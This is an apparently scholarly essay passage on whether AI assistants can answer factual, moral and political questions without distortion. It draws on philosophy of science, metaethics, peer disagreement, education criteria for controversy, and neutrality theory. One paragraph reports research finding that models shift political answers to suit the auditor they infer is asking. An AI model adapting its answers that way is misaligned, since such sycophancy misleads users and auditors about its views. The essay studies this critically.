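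The philosopher Stephen John takes a position between the two camps. He treats inductive risk as a problem about what scientists owe their audience, and argues that it doesn't justify using moral values when scientists address the general public. His reasons for keeping values out of public communication are themselves partly moral or political. An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into his scheme, because it talks to one person at a time and may know a good deal about her, but its developer has trained it the same way for everyone.

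### Choosing which facts to mention

Even an answer that states only established facts leaves most facts out. Suppose a city had 100 murders in 1990, 40 in 2014 and 60 last year. One assistant tells a user that murders have risen by 50% since 2014, while another tells her that they have fallen by 40% since 1990. Both statements are true, but they would give her opposite impressions of the city.

Rudner thought that scientists' choice of questions made a poor argument against the value-free ideal. Defenders of the ideal could reply that scientists make this choice before the science begins, so it doesn't affect whether their findings are justified. That reply works less well for an AI assistant, because even after the user has chosen the question, someone or something has to choose which facts go into the answer.

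The user's purpose often narrows the choice. If she asks whether the city is safer than when she left it in 1990, the right comparison is with 1990, and an assistant that gave only the rise since 2014 would mislead her. But if she asks whether the city has a crime problem, her question doesn't settle whether to compare the city with its past or with other cities, or which year to start from. An assistant could give several comparisons, but it would still have to choose which to include and which to put first.

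### Words that describe and judge

The third way values enter is through vocabulary. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that some words, which philosophers call thick concepts, describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a teacher cruel, for example, both criticises her and describes how she behaves. Putnam doubted that anyone could split such a word into a purely factual part and a separate judgment.

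Researchers often make empirical claims in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgment. Alexandrova calls these "mixed claims" in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, and her examples include the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as functioning well. A new parent may be tired and irritable for much of the day but very satisfied with life, so whether children make people better off may depend on which measure a researcher uses. More data would not show which definition of well-being is right.

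Official poverty statistics raise the same problem. According to the US Census Bureau, the official poverty rate stayed at about 11.5% between 2021 and 2022, while its supplemental measure rose from 7.8% to 12.4%. The supplemental measure accounts for taxes and non-cash benefits, and large pandemic tax credits had just expired. If a user had asked in 2023 whether poverty was rising, an assistant could have cited government figures to support either "no" or "yes, sharply".

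The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way round this in 1961. He distinguished appraising something, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether the thing meets it, from estimating how far it has the features the ideal requires. An assistant can follow his advice by naming the measure, as in "on the official measure, poverty barely changed". Someone who dislikes the measure can still accept that sentence. This works well for a user who wants a statistic, but a user who wants to know whether poor people are worse off still needs someone to judge which measure best captures what she means. Alexandrova argues that science should keep its mixed claims and adopt rules for using them responsibly. Betz acknowledges that his defence of the value-free ideal doesn't address this criticism.

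### Objectivity as a matter of procedure

This does not make every factual claim a matter of taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity* treats faithfulness to facts and freedom from value commitments as separate conceptions of objectivity, and people can give up the second without the first. Douglas (2004), in *The irreducible complexity of objectivity*, observes that people who call a result objective are at least endorsing it and asking others to trust it. She asks what could justify that trust and distinguishes several kinds of objectivity, some of which concern how people reason and interact with one another.

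In her later book, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In an indirect role, they help decide how much evidence a claim needs, as with the drug and the belt buckles. In a direct role, they serve as reasons to accept the claim, as when a researcher accepts a result because she wants it to be true. Douglas rules out the direct role when scientists are deciding what the evidence supports. A developer that inflates the number of women senators violates this rule, because it substitutes its values for the evidence. Rejecting the value-free ideal therefore doesn't excuse the kind of distortion that the FTC fears.

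The distinction is harder to apply when a developer demands near-certainty for unwelcome claims and very little evidence for welcome ones. The developer's values then play only an indirect role, but the resulting answers may be almost as one-sided as if they played a direct one. A critic would have to show that the consequences of error do not justify such different standards of evidence.

The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities instead of individuals. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that a scientific community is objective to the extent that it has public forums for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares standards that critics can appeal to, and gives qualified members equal intellectual authority. Scientists may not notice their own values, and critics with different values are more likely to notice them. Alexandrova similarly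 proposes that researchers who make mixed claims should identify the value judgments in their measures, check whether their results hold up under rival judgments, and consult the people affected. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she writes that the field's legitimacy depends on openness and inclusion, not on finding the true theory of well-being.

The arguments from inductive risk, selection and vocabulary don't defeat these accounts, because the accounts don't require anyone to work without values. They could apply to AI developers. A company that published its instructions to raters and changed them in response to criticism would meet Longino's standards better than one that kept them secret. But a good procedure can still produce a wrong answer, especially if everyone involved shares a blind spot. A regulator can also find fault with a company's procedure without learning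 what the undistorted answer would have been.

### Measuring honesty and political preference separately

A researcher can easily test one aspect of procedure from outside by giving an assistant pairs of cases that differ only in their politics and checking whether it judges them by the same standard. Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock include such tests in a framework published in *Theory and Society* in 2026. They had also outlined the framework in a Manifund funding proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*.

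Rozado and Tetlock want to measure viewpoint preference and epistemic integrity separately. Viewpoint preference is the tendency to describe one side's people, institutions or opinions more favourably, whether or not the facts justify it. Epistemic integrity combines skills such as weighing evidence impartially, presenting each side's arguments without caricature, recalling facts correctly and making well-calibrated forecasts. They define ideological bias as viewpoint preference × (1 − epistemic integrity). An assistant with a viewpoint preference of 0.6 and an epistemic integrity of 0.9 would have a bias of 0.06. If its integrity fell to 0.5, its bias would rise to 0.30.

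Their scheme improves on counting which side an assistant favours, because sometimes the evidence favours one side. Rozado and Tetlock point out that a federal executive order of July 2025 requires AI systems used by the government to be both neutral and truth-seeking, but gives no guidance on what to do when these aims conflict. With two scores, an official could at least see when they do.

The formula is less convincing than the separation behind it. An assistant that handles most subjects perfectly but makes nearly all its mistakes in one party's favour could have an integrity score of 0.9, and the formula would shrink its bias just as much as if the mistakes were spread evenly. The formula would also give a bias of zero to an assistant with perfect integrity that always sided with one party on abortion. That makes sense only if evidence could settle the question, or if a preference that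 evidence can't settle doesn't count as bias.

Viewpoint preference is also hard to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that the usual questionnaires partly measure how much a model adapts its answers to the kind of person it infers is asking. A left-leaning score may therefore reflect the model's guess about the researcher as well as a stable preference.

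Rozado and Tetlock's consistency tests avoid some of this trouble. In a 2026 update on the Manifund page, Rozado reported results from thirty language models. In one set of experiments, the models judged largely apolitical material, such as mathematical proofs, computer code and CVs, while the researchers varied the politics of the person associated with it. The models favoured left-leaning people slightly on average, and more capable models did so less. In the other set, the models judged politically charged evidence, such as research designs, news articles and data on the effects of policies. The tilt to the left was larger in this set, and more capable models showed no comparable improvement. Instructions to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the tilt but did not remove it.

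This is better evidence of distortion than a score on a political questionnaire. If a model rates the same research design more highly when the result pleases the left, it has judged the design by something other than its quality. Some of the other tasks are harder to interpret. A reader may reasonably trust one news source more than another because of its record, so changing the source can change how strong the evidence is. Rozado had no human results for comparison yet, so it is unclear whether the models were more or less consistent than the people who use them.

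### When truthfulness training moved models to the left

An earlier experiment suggests that accuracy and political preference can be hard to separate in practice. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied reward models, which score possible answers during post-training so that a person doesn't have to judge each one. They first tested three existing models that others had trained on human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones.

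Human raters may have political preferences, so Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained base models of three sizes on each of four collections, which covered school science, claims drawn from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and simple facts that other AI models had written. The new reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the gap usually grew with model size.

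The experiment doesn't show that the facts favour the left. The collections contained very little political material, and the researchers removed what they found. Training a model to recognise true statements about chemistry doesn't teach it whether labour unions are good for the country. The lean also varied by topic, and was especially strong on unions but towards the conservative statements on taxation and the death penalty.

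A more likely explanation is that the models learned to reward some feature that true statements happened to share with left-leaning ones, such as a textbook tone. Fulay and colleagues tested a crude version of this idea with a much simpler model that used only three-word sequences. It could account for the lean in the AI-written facts but not in the other three collections. The researchers did not determine the cause, and they warned that their models might have learned quirks of the collections instead of truth.

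The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its largest model had 6.9 billion parameters and came from a family released in 2023. Rozado's newer results do not show the same steady growth of bias in more capable models, since one of his two kinds of asymmetry shrank as capability increased. However, Rozado compared judgments of evidence, while Fulay and colleagues compared scores for political opinions. The older study is still a concrete example of a political lean that nobody intended.

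### What remains for simple questions

The FTC's premise holds up well for the question about senators. The records make the answer at least 99.9% certain, so an adviser would withhold it only if they considered stating a false answer more than 999 times as bad as withholding a true one. People's values don't ordinarily differ that much. The question also makes clear which fact the user wants, and nobody disputes how to count senators. The FTC can therefore use Betz's class of facts that people rightly take for granted as a baseline. That class includes many things people ask assistants about, such as drug doses, election dates and the text of laws.

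Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but argue that there is no clear way to describe a model's behaviour as a whole in those terms. This is too strong if it means that nobody can compare assistants for accuracy, since a tester can ask two of them the same thousand factual questions and count the errors. But the tester has to choose the questions and decide whether a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong election date, so the overall score depends on the tester's judgment in a way that the individual facts do not.

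The baseline becomes less firm as experts agree less. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with a panel of leading economists, using 45,983 individual responses to 885 propositions. The models generally agreed with the direction of the experts' consensus, but did systematically worse where the experts were divided. Part of the difference may arise because a divided panel provides no single verdict for a model to match. An assistant can still report the division accurately. If economists disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, it can give the range of their estimates and explain why they differ. But a user who asked whether Congress should raise the minimum wage would also need to know how to weigh some workers' lost jobs against other workers' higher pay, and she could not learn that from the estimates.

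## Do contested moral questions have correct answers, and who decides what is contested?

If there is a correct answer to how heavily some workers' lost jobs should count against other workers' higher pay, an accurate assistant ought to give it. This suggests a third baseline, under which an answer to a moral question is undistorted if it matches the correct moral view. Few people would write this baseline into a regulation, but many rely on it when they complain about AI answers. People who object that an assistant won't call abortion murder think it has withheld a truth, and so do people who object that it treats a basic right as a matter of opinion.

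### What a moral answer could be accurate about

Whether a neutral baseline exists depends on what moral claims are, which is a question in metaethics. Moral realists hold that moral claims state facts, and that some of them are true whatever anyone thinks. For a realist, slavery was wrong in ancient Athens even if hardly any free Athenian objected to it. Whether abortion is wrong may then have a correct answer too, and even a careful description of both sides would leave it out. Accuracy could require an AI assistant to take a side and tell a large share of its users they are mistaken.

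Moral realism doesn't establish which side of a contested question is correct. A realist who opposes abortion and a realist who defends it both believe in moral facts, but each would find the other's ideal assistant badly distorted. Realism is also compatible with some moral questions having no single best answer, such as which of two equally worthwhile careers to choose.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's moral code or a person's own principles. "Polygamy is wrong" might be true by the prevailing code in Norway and false by the one in Saudi Arabia. On this view, an assistant can be accurate once somebody has chosen the standard. A society's code won't always provide one, since Americans, for example, don't share a single code on abortion. If the standard is the user's own principles, the accurate answer may differ for a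 devout Catholic and a libertarian. An assistant that followed this rule would look much like one that simply agreed with its users, which most people consider a fault.

Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes instead of describing facts. In the version A. J. Ayer made famous in the 1930s, someone who says "slavery is wrong" is voicing disapproval of it, so the statement is neither true nor false. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn do let people call moral claims true, because they think calling a moral claim true is a way of endorsing it. Blackburn could therefore say that an assistant that defended slavery was mistaken, but he would be making a moral criticism, and someone with different attitudes would make a different one.

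J. L. Mackie held a bleaker view, the error theory. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory* (2019) contrasts him with Ayer, who thought that people make no mistake when they use moral language, since they mean only to express emotion. Mackie thought that people do mean to state objective moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so their moral claims are always false. His theory would be a strange standard for a consumer product, because an assistant that called torture wrong would be telling its user something false.

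If Ayer or Mackie is right, accuracy cannot settle how an assistant should answer the moral part of a question. Suppose two developers train assistants that describe the medicine and law of abortion correctly, but one trains its assistant to favour abortion rights and the other trains its assistant to oppose them. Neither assistant is more accurate. The FTC could still complain that the developers had hidden this training, but not that they had suppressed accuracy.

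### Mackie's argument from disagreement

In one argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie asked what best explains why people disagree so much about morality and so rarely resolve their disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* recounts his example of two cultures that disagree about monogamy. One possible explanation is that there is an objective fact about monogamy and one culture is worse placed to discover it. Mackie thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they grew up with it, and that moral judgments in general "reflect adherence to and participation in different ways of life".

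He didn't think disagreement alone proved his point, since scientists disagree too. But scientists typically disagree because their evidence is incomplete, and it is hard to believe that any society adopted monogamy after drawing a risky inference from incomplete evidence.

Defenders of objective morality reply that people may apply the same principles in different circumstances. Two societies can agree that children should look after their elderly parents but disagree about nursing homes because only one has good ones. Mackie accepted that this explains some of the variation, but thought people usually react to a practice directly, without applying a general principle.

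The reply works better for some disputes than for others. Many supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage agree that the incomes of poor workers matter but disagree about how the law would affect those incomes. People who disagree about abortion often disagree about the moral importance of a fetus, and different circumstances don't explain that disagreement.

The history of slavery is awkward for Mackie. Educated people defended slavery for thousands of years and almost nobody does now, and many abolitionists came from societies that depended on it. Mackie answered that reformers usually extend rules they already accept, for the sake of consistency. A Christian who believed that all souls were equal before God could have come to reject slavery this way. A realist can describe the same history as people reasoning their way to a moral truth, so the history doesn't settle which view is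 right.

Even if Mackie's argument succeeds, a developer can't use it to justify keeping an assistant silent about abortion while letting it condemn slavery, because his conclusion applies to every moral claim.

### Is "there is no right answer" neutral?

An assistant might try to avoid taking sides by telling users that moral questions have no right answers. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996) attacked this kind of neutrality in *Objectivity and Truth*, where he argued against philosophers who deny that any moral opinion is objectively true but claim to take no side in moral disputes. He called them Archimedean, after Archimedes, who supposedly said he could move the earth if he had a place outside it to stand. Dworkin argued that there is no place outside morality from which to judge it.

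Suppose one person says that abortion is wrong, a second says that it is permissible, and a third says that neither is right because there is no correct answer. On Dworkin's view, the third person has contradicted the first. If nothing makes abortion wrong, a woman who has one does nothing wrong, and that moral conclusion needs a moral argument. Dworkin distinguished the third person's position from uncertainty. People who are undecided about abortion may simply find the arguments inconclusive, but people who say that the question has no answer are making a claim that they have to defend.

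The philosopher Raff Donelson thinks Dworkin is probably wrong to rule out a view from outside morality. One reply to Dworkin is that "permissible" is also a moral verdict, which the sceptic rejects along with "wrong". Similarly, if no god exists, then no god forbids or permits eating pork.

This seems logically right, but it wouldn't make the sceptical answer neutral for an assistant's users. A woman who asks whether it would be wrong to end her pregnancy may well take "there is no right answer" as permission. Many people on both sides of the abortion debate believe there is a right answer and that they know it, so the assistant would be telling them all they are mistaken. It could instead say that thoughtful people disagree, which anyone can check and both realists and sceptics can accept.

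### When equally informed people disagree

Someone can believe that a moral question has a correct answer and still doubt that anyone knows it. Philosophers study this problem through disagreements between epistemic peers, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two figures as about equally likely.

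He says the same about harder judgments. Two doctors study the same patient, and one puts the probability of a diagnosis at 65%, the other at 35%. The treatment for that diagnosis is excruciating. The first doctor can't reasonably admit that her colleague's estimate has as much support as her own and then order the treatment because she happens to hold the higher one.

The philosopher Adam Elga defends a general rule called the equal weight view. When two people discover that they disagree, each should be as confident of being right as they would have been before working through the question, had they known they would disagree. Between peers, that confidence is 50%. Elga gives the example of two friends who often disagree about which horse won a close race. If one of them stays 70% confident that she is right in each of 100 such disagreements, she must expect that she was right in about 70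 and her friend in about 30. Without checking any results, she would conclude that she is the better judge, which is absurd.

Thomas Kelly, whose definition of bias appeared earlier, took the opposite side in his early work, arguing that what a person should believe depends on the evidence and arguments, not on how many people accept them. Suppose that philosophers in one world are evenly divided over a puzzle, while in another world, with the same arguments, they all happen to favour one solution. Kelly denied that a student who had studied the arguments should be more confident of that solution in the second world. Christensen replies with the example of a diner who gets $43 when her 17 companions, all expert calculators, get $45. She would be irrational to keep full confidence in her answer, even if it turned out to be correct.

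Kelly later gave peers' opinions some weight, though he still denied that they always cancel out a good argument. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not every philosopher accepts the equal weight view, so its supporters seem bound by their own rule to lose confidence in it.

Christensen's cases make it hard to deny that people should sometimes move toward the view of someone who disagrees with them, but it is less clear that they should do so over abortion. Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about whether people have souls, when doctors may stop treating a dying infant and what rights are. Ann therefore doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to suspend judgment. If Ann set aside all her beliefs on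 these related subjects, she would have no basis for rating Beth's moral judgment.

This lets Ann stay confident, but it means she defers mainly to people who already agree with her. A developer that reasoned like Ann would count people who shared its staff's politics as peers and train its assistant to state their conclusions confidently. Beth would have no reason to trust those answers. A regulator couldn't settle the matter without deciding whether Ann or Beth was the better judge.

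Christensen is more willing to accept that disagreement should often lead people to suspend belief. He adds that this wouldn't lead to general scepticism, because there is little disagreement among peers in much of mathematics, science and everyday life. His view could justify a reticent assistant even if realism is true. If the arguments about abortion leave a careful judge close to 50% confident in each side, a confident verdict would misrepresent them, and an honest assistant would say it was unsure. But on Kelly's early view, if the arguments in fact strongly favour one side, an assistant that said it was unsure would understate their strength.

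A developer could also defend reticence without taking a position on peer disagreement. A popular assistant can give the same bad moral advice to millions of people, whereas a friend would mislead only one. Even a developer confident of its view might think that people should work such questions out for themselves. That is a good reason for reticence, but it is a moral reason and doesn't follow from a commitment to accuracy.

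Reticence can also do harm. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, argues that when false beliefs on a subject would have grave consequences, it is immoral for a teacher who knows the truth to leave students believing a falsehood. An assistant in 1850 that gave slaveholders and abolitionists equal respect would have withheld a truth that mattered to more than three million enslaved people. To avoid that mistake, a developer has to decide which questions call for reticence.

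### Three tests for a contested question

Teachers have long had to decide which questions to treat as contested. Philosophers of education distinguish directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a view is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only to help them understand it. They agree that each approach suits some questions, but disagree about how to sort them. Anders and Shudak compare the main proposals in *Criteria for Controversy* (2016).

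Under the simplest test, the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. The philosopher Robert Dearden rejected this criterion in 1981. He pointed out that children argue about countries' capital cities, but an atlas settles the argument. If disagreement were enough, a group could turn a fact into an open question just by denying it.

Dearden preferred an epistemic criterion, by which a question is controversial if contrary views "can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Michael Hand defended this test in 2008 and again in *Revisited* (2025). He argues that the central aim of education is to make students rational, so teachers should encourage a belief only when the evidence for it is good enough.

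Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy, such as freedom and equality, don't imply an answer. Hand objects that public values may limit what the state can force people to do, but a teacher who gives advice isn't forcing anyone. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. Many people once condemned divorce as a threat to the stable families that democracy needed, and later came to see it as a free choice between adults.

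In the table below, a "yes" means that the question counts as contested.

| Question | Can people reasonably hold contrary views? | Do people in fact disagree? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans warming the planet? | No | Yes | Yes, but only because values can't settle a question about the climate |
| Was slavery wrong? | No, unless moral claims can't be known at all | Hardly at all now, but bitterly in 1850 | No |
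| Should abortion be legal? | Yes, according to Anders and Shudak | Yes | It depends on the country, and on who interprets its values |

The three tests give the same answer about slavery today, but they would not have in 1850. Fifteen US states allowed slavery then, and a teacher in one of them who followed local public values would have taught that it was acceptable. Only the epistemic criterion could have given the right answer, and only if some moral claims are better supported than others. Someone who accepted the error theory could not use that criterion to condemn slavery.

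The political criterion gives different results for abortion at different times and places. The US Supreme Court treated abortion as a constitutional right from 1973 until 2022, when it returned the question to legislatures. France added a guaranteed freedom to have an abortion to its constitution in 2024. If a constitution expresses a country's public values, abortion is an open question in the United States and a settled one in France. Opponents of abortion would reply that public values include the equal protection of human life, and that the French have misapplied them.

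The epistemic criterion looks more stable, but people who use it reach different results. Anders and Shudak think that reasonable people hold opposing views on abortion, gun rights and same-sex marriage, so all three count as contested. In *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue*, Hand applied the same criterion to a closely related question. He concluded that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible and that teachers shouldn't present the matter as open. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to his later work, warns that teachers may mistake controversial moral standards for uncontroversial ones. An AI developer could make the same mistake, and it would affect far more people.

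Anders and Shudak propose a further condition for counting a question as contested, which is that the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree on it. This works well for questions about the climate, but for abortion somebody would first have to decide whether the experts are doctors, lawyers, philosophers or priests.

Hess and McAvoy, in *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, instead treat a political issue as open if it has traction in the public sphere, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. This test plausibly makes abortion an open issue, and it spares teachers from judging whose views are reasonable. But if it applied to every question, the cause of global warming would become an open issue whenever a party disputed it. Hess avoids this by separating empirical questions from policy questions. She told the education magazine Kappan that whether humans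 cause warming is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question.

### Newspapers and the climate

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study of it, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), shows what can happen when journalists treat any public dispute as a reason for even-handedness. The study took a random sample of 636 from the 3,543 news stories about global warming it found in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Of the sampled stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

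About 53% of these articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised doubts about it. Coverage in 1988 and 1989 mostly matched what scientists were saying, but from 1990 onwards the papers gave balanced accounts significantly more often than the scientific consensus warranted.

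Boykoff and Boykoff probably overstate the problem in the early 1990s, because they measure the whole period against one consensus. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change said that the warming so far could be largely natural, and that scientists probably wouldn't clearly detect a human effect for a decade or more. By 2001 it attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, which made equal treatment much harder to defend.

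The study also shows how people can manufacture a controversy. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan, leaked in 1998, in which industry opponents of climate action proposed to spend $600,000 on media relations and to measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If a developer used the behavioural criterion, a campaign like this could change what its assistant treated as settled without producing any new evidence.

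Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 stories on what to do about warming. About 78% gave roughly equal attention to different approaches, from cautious and voluntary measures to urgent and mandatory ones. They call this coverage biased too, arguing that scientists generally agreed that immediate and mandatory action was needed. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a problem with false balance, but objects that the study fails to separate what the science says from what people ought to do.

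The objection is sound. Boykoff and Boykoff concede in a footnote that "no absolute standard of non-distortion exists", and they define bias as divergence from the scientific consensus. Climate scientists are the right authority on what is warming the planet, but they have no special authority on how much today's coal miners should give up for people who will live in 2100. When a user asks an assistant what the United States should do about climate change, the reply has to deal with both matters. It should say without hedging that humans are warming the planet, and it can then treat a carbon tax as a question on which reasonable people differ.

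## Can one answer treat opposing sides neutrally?

If reasonable people disagree about a carbon tax, a developer may stop looking for the correct answer and try to be even-handed instead. Balance between the sides is the fourth candidate for a baseline. By this standard, an answer is distorted if it favours one side, regardless of which side is right. But it is hard to say what counts as favouring a side.

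### Helping each side equally

In 1975 the philosopher Alan Montefiore defined neutrality as doing one's best to "help or hinder the various parties concerned in an equal degree". *Neutrality of Law Towards Religion* (Sadurski, 1990) quotes this definition and a reply from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, who objected that a country that sold weapons to both sides in a war to weaken them both would count as neutral. Kołakowski thought a neutral party should deliberately avoid influencing the outcome. Few AI assistants could meet that standard, since almost any informative answer about a carbon tax might change somebody's mind.

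Montefiore saw that his definition could have odd results. He imagined a father whose two children each ask for his support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. He is neutral either way, but the younger child may not see it like that. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts that the philosopher Joseph Raz used this example to show that neutrality and fairness are different. A poorly funded campaign that wants an assistant to give its arguments extra room because its opponents can afford more advertising is asking for fairness rather than neutrality.

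Whether help is equal also depends on the starting point it is measured from. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz considered Uruguay's position during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay traded with neither country but could have exported something useful to both armies that only one of them lacked. If withholding the goods hindered that army, Uruguay had to start exporting them to remain neutral. Yet most people would say that starting to supply one side in the middle of a war breaks neutrality. The verdicts differ because the first takes what Uruguay could have done as the baseline, and the second takes what it had been doing before.

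Raz discussed an argument that there are always several such base lines, with "no rational grounds to prefer one to the others". Sadurski replied that the warring countries had rational expectations about who would supply them, and that these expectations determine what counts as interference. Iwasa objected that expectations vary with people's assumptions. Sadurski seems right about Uruguay, because neither army had any reason to count on its help. But AI assistants have answered political questions for only a few years, and people have not settled on what to expect from them.

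The same answer can favour either side, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose 100 undecided people ask an assistant about a carbon tax, and afterwards 30 support the tax, 20 oppose it and 50 are still undecided. Compared with no answer, the assistant has helped the supporters, who gained ten more people than the opponents did. But suppose these people would otherwise have read newspapers, which would have produced 35 supporters and 15 opponents. Compared with that, the assistant has helped the opponents, because there are five fewer supporters and five more opponents.

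### Aims, reasons, effects and treatment

Political philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality as a duty of the state. Supporters of this doctrine think the state should stay neutral about what makes a life good, just as it should about religion. Richard Arneson, a critic of the doctrine, describes it in *Liberal neutrality on the good* as an extension of religious tolerance. He distinguishes neutrality of aim, of justification and of effect.

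A government violates neutrality of aim when it acts to make one way of life more or less successful, for example by funding Catholic schools so that more children will grow up Catholic. It violates neutrality of justification when its basic reason is that one way of life is better than another. A ban on gambling violates neutrality of justification if legislators think gamblers waste their lives, but not if they are worried only about gamblers' unpaid debts. The ban aims to reduce gambling in both cases, so a policy can be neutral in its justification without being neutral in its aim.

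Neutrality of effect requires a policy to leave rival ways of life equally successful relative to some baseline, and hardly any policy does. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, points out that even basic freedoms fail this test, because dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are free to leave. He thinks neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification, by contrast, permit too much. Legislators who don't care whether the majority's religion is true might make it official only because they expect citizens to obey a state associated with it. Patten counts their aim and justification as neutral, even though an official church is the standard example of a state taking sides.

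Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that signs up. Softball players benefit greatly, while the town's few cricketers can't find enough people for a match. The effects are unequal, but the town has treated the two sports alike. If it taxed softball equipment at 15% and cricket equipment at 25%, it would be treating them unequally, even if nobody changed sport as a result. De Vries (2020) rejects Patten's and other attempts to equalise what the state does for different ways of life, arguing that they fail to respect citizens' moral equality.

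Sadurski's work on religion shows that judging whether treatment is neutral also requires a baseline. Some American schools once let religious pupils leave early for religious instruction. Critics of making these pupils wait until the end of the school day said it discouraged religion. Sadurski replies that pupils who take private language classes also have to wait, and nobody calls that hostility to languages. In his view, the critics' baseline was a tradition that privileged religion. People who are used to newspapers that share their politics may make the same mistake and see an even-handed assistant as hostile to their side.

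### Why a duty of the state may not bind a company

Defenders of state neutrality usually don't require the state's effects to be neutral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. John Rawls thought it futile to try to counteract institutions' effects on people's beliefs. He defended neutrality of aim, under which the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (roughly, a whole view of how to live) over another. According to Patten, he used the word "neutrality" reluctantly and limited the requirement to constitutional essentials. Charles Larmore defended neutrality of justification, under which principles are neutral if people can justify them "without appealing to the controversial views of the good life" that they happen to hold.

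The usual arguments for these duties depend on what states can do to people. Patten imagines a local authority that spends public money on an expensive lacrosse facility and nothing on other pastimes. This is unfair to residents who dislike lacrosse, because the law makes them pay for other people's enjoyment. A private investor who builds the same facility takes nothing from them. Patten says a government's fairness-based reason to be neutral does not apply to individuals in the same way. By the same reasoning, a Catholic publisher could openly sell an assistant that opposes assisted dying without wronging people who disagree.

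In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) start from Rawls's definition and state, without argument, that the principles behind it also apply to private actors such as AI developers. One could argue that a few companies now answer political questions for more than a billion people, and that a user who dislikes one assistant's slant has few alternatives. That would be a reason for the largest companies to be neutral, but not for the Catholic publisher. A company can also take on the duty by promising neutrality, but it would then need to say which kind it meant, as universities have found. The American Association of University Professors notes that "institutional neutrality" has no single definition and has covered both silence on political matters and bans on statements by individual departments.

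Rawls and Larmore wanted the state to be neutral between ways of life, not between policies. A legislature voting on assisted dying has to allow it or leave it illegal, and Larmore would ask only that the legislators' reasons not depend on, say, a belief that life belongs to God. An assistant can describe both policies and recommend neither, so in that respect neutrality is easier for an assistant than for a legislature.

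### "Should assisted dying be legal?"

Suppose someone in a country where assisted dying is illegal asks an assistant whether it should be legal. Supporters of legalization say that dying people should be able to end their suffering when they choose. Opponents say that some old or disabled people would feel pressure to die, or that helping someone to die is always wrong. The developer could have trained the assistant to refuse to answer, to summarize both sides equally, or to give each side space in proportion to its support among either the public or experts.

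Anyone judging the developer's aim has to look beyond the answer. A developer might choose a two-sided summary to avoid influencing anyone, while a campaign group might choose the same words because equal space makes its weak case look stronger, much as opponents of climate action gained from balanced newspaper coverage. The table therefore assumes the developer isn't trying to help either side.

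| Answer | Neutral in justification? | Neutral in treatment? | Neutral in effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes, if the reason for refusing isn't a view about assisted dying | Yes, because neither side gets anything | Yes, compared with what users already believed; no, if silence protects the existing law |
| Two-sided summary | Yes | Yes, if there are only two sides | Probably not, because the less familiar case has more to gain |
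| Weighted by public opinion | Yes, if the reason is that every citizen counts equally | Between citizens, yes; between sides, no | Probably not, because the majority gets more room |
| Weighted by expert opinion | Not if the developer thinks the experts' moral views are better | No, unless the experts are evenly divided | Probably not, because the experts' side gets more room |

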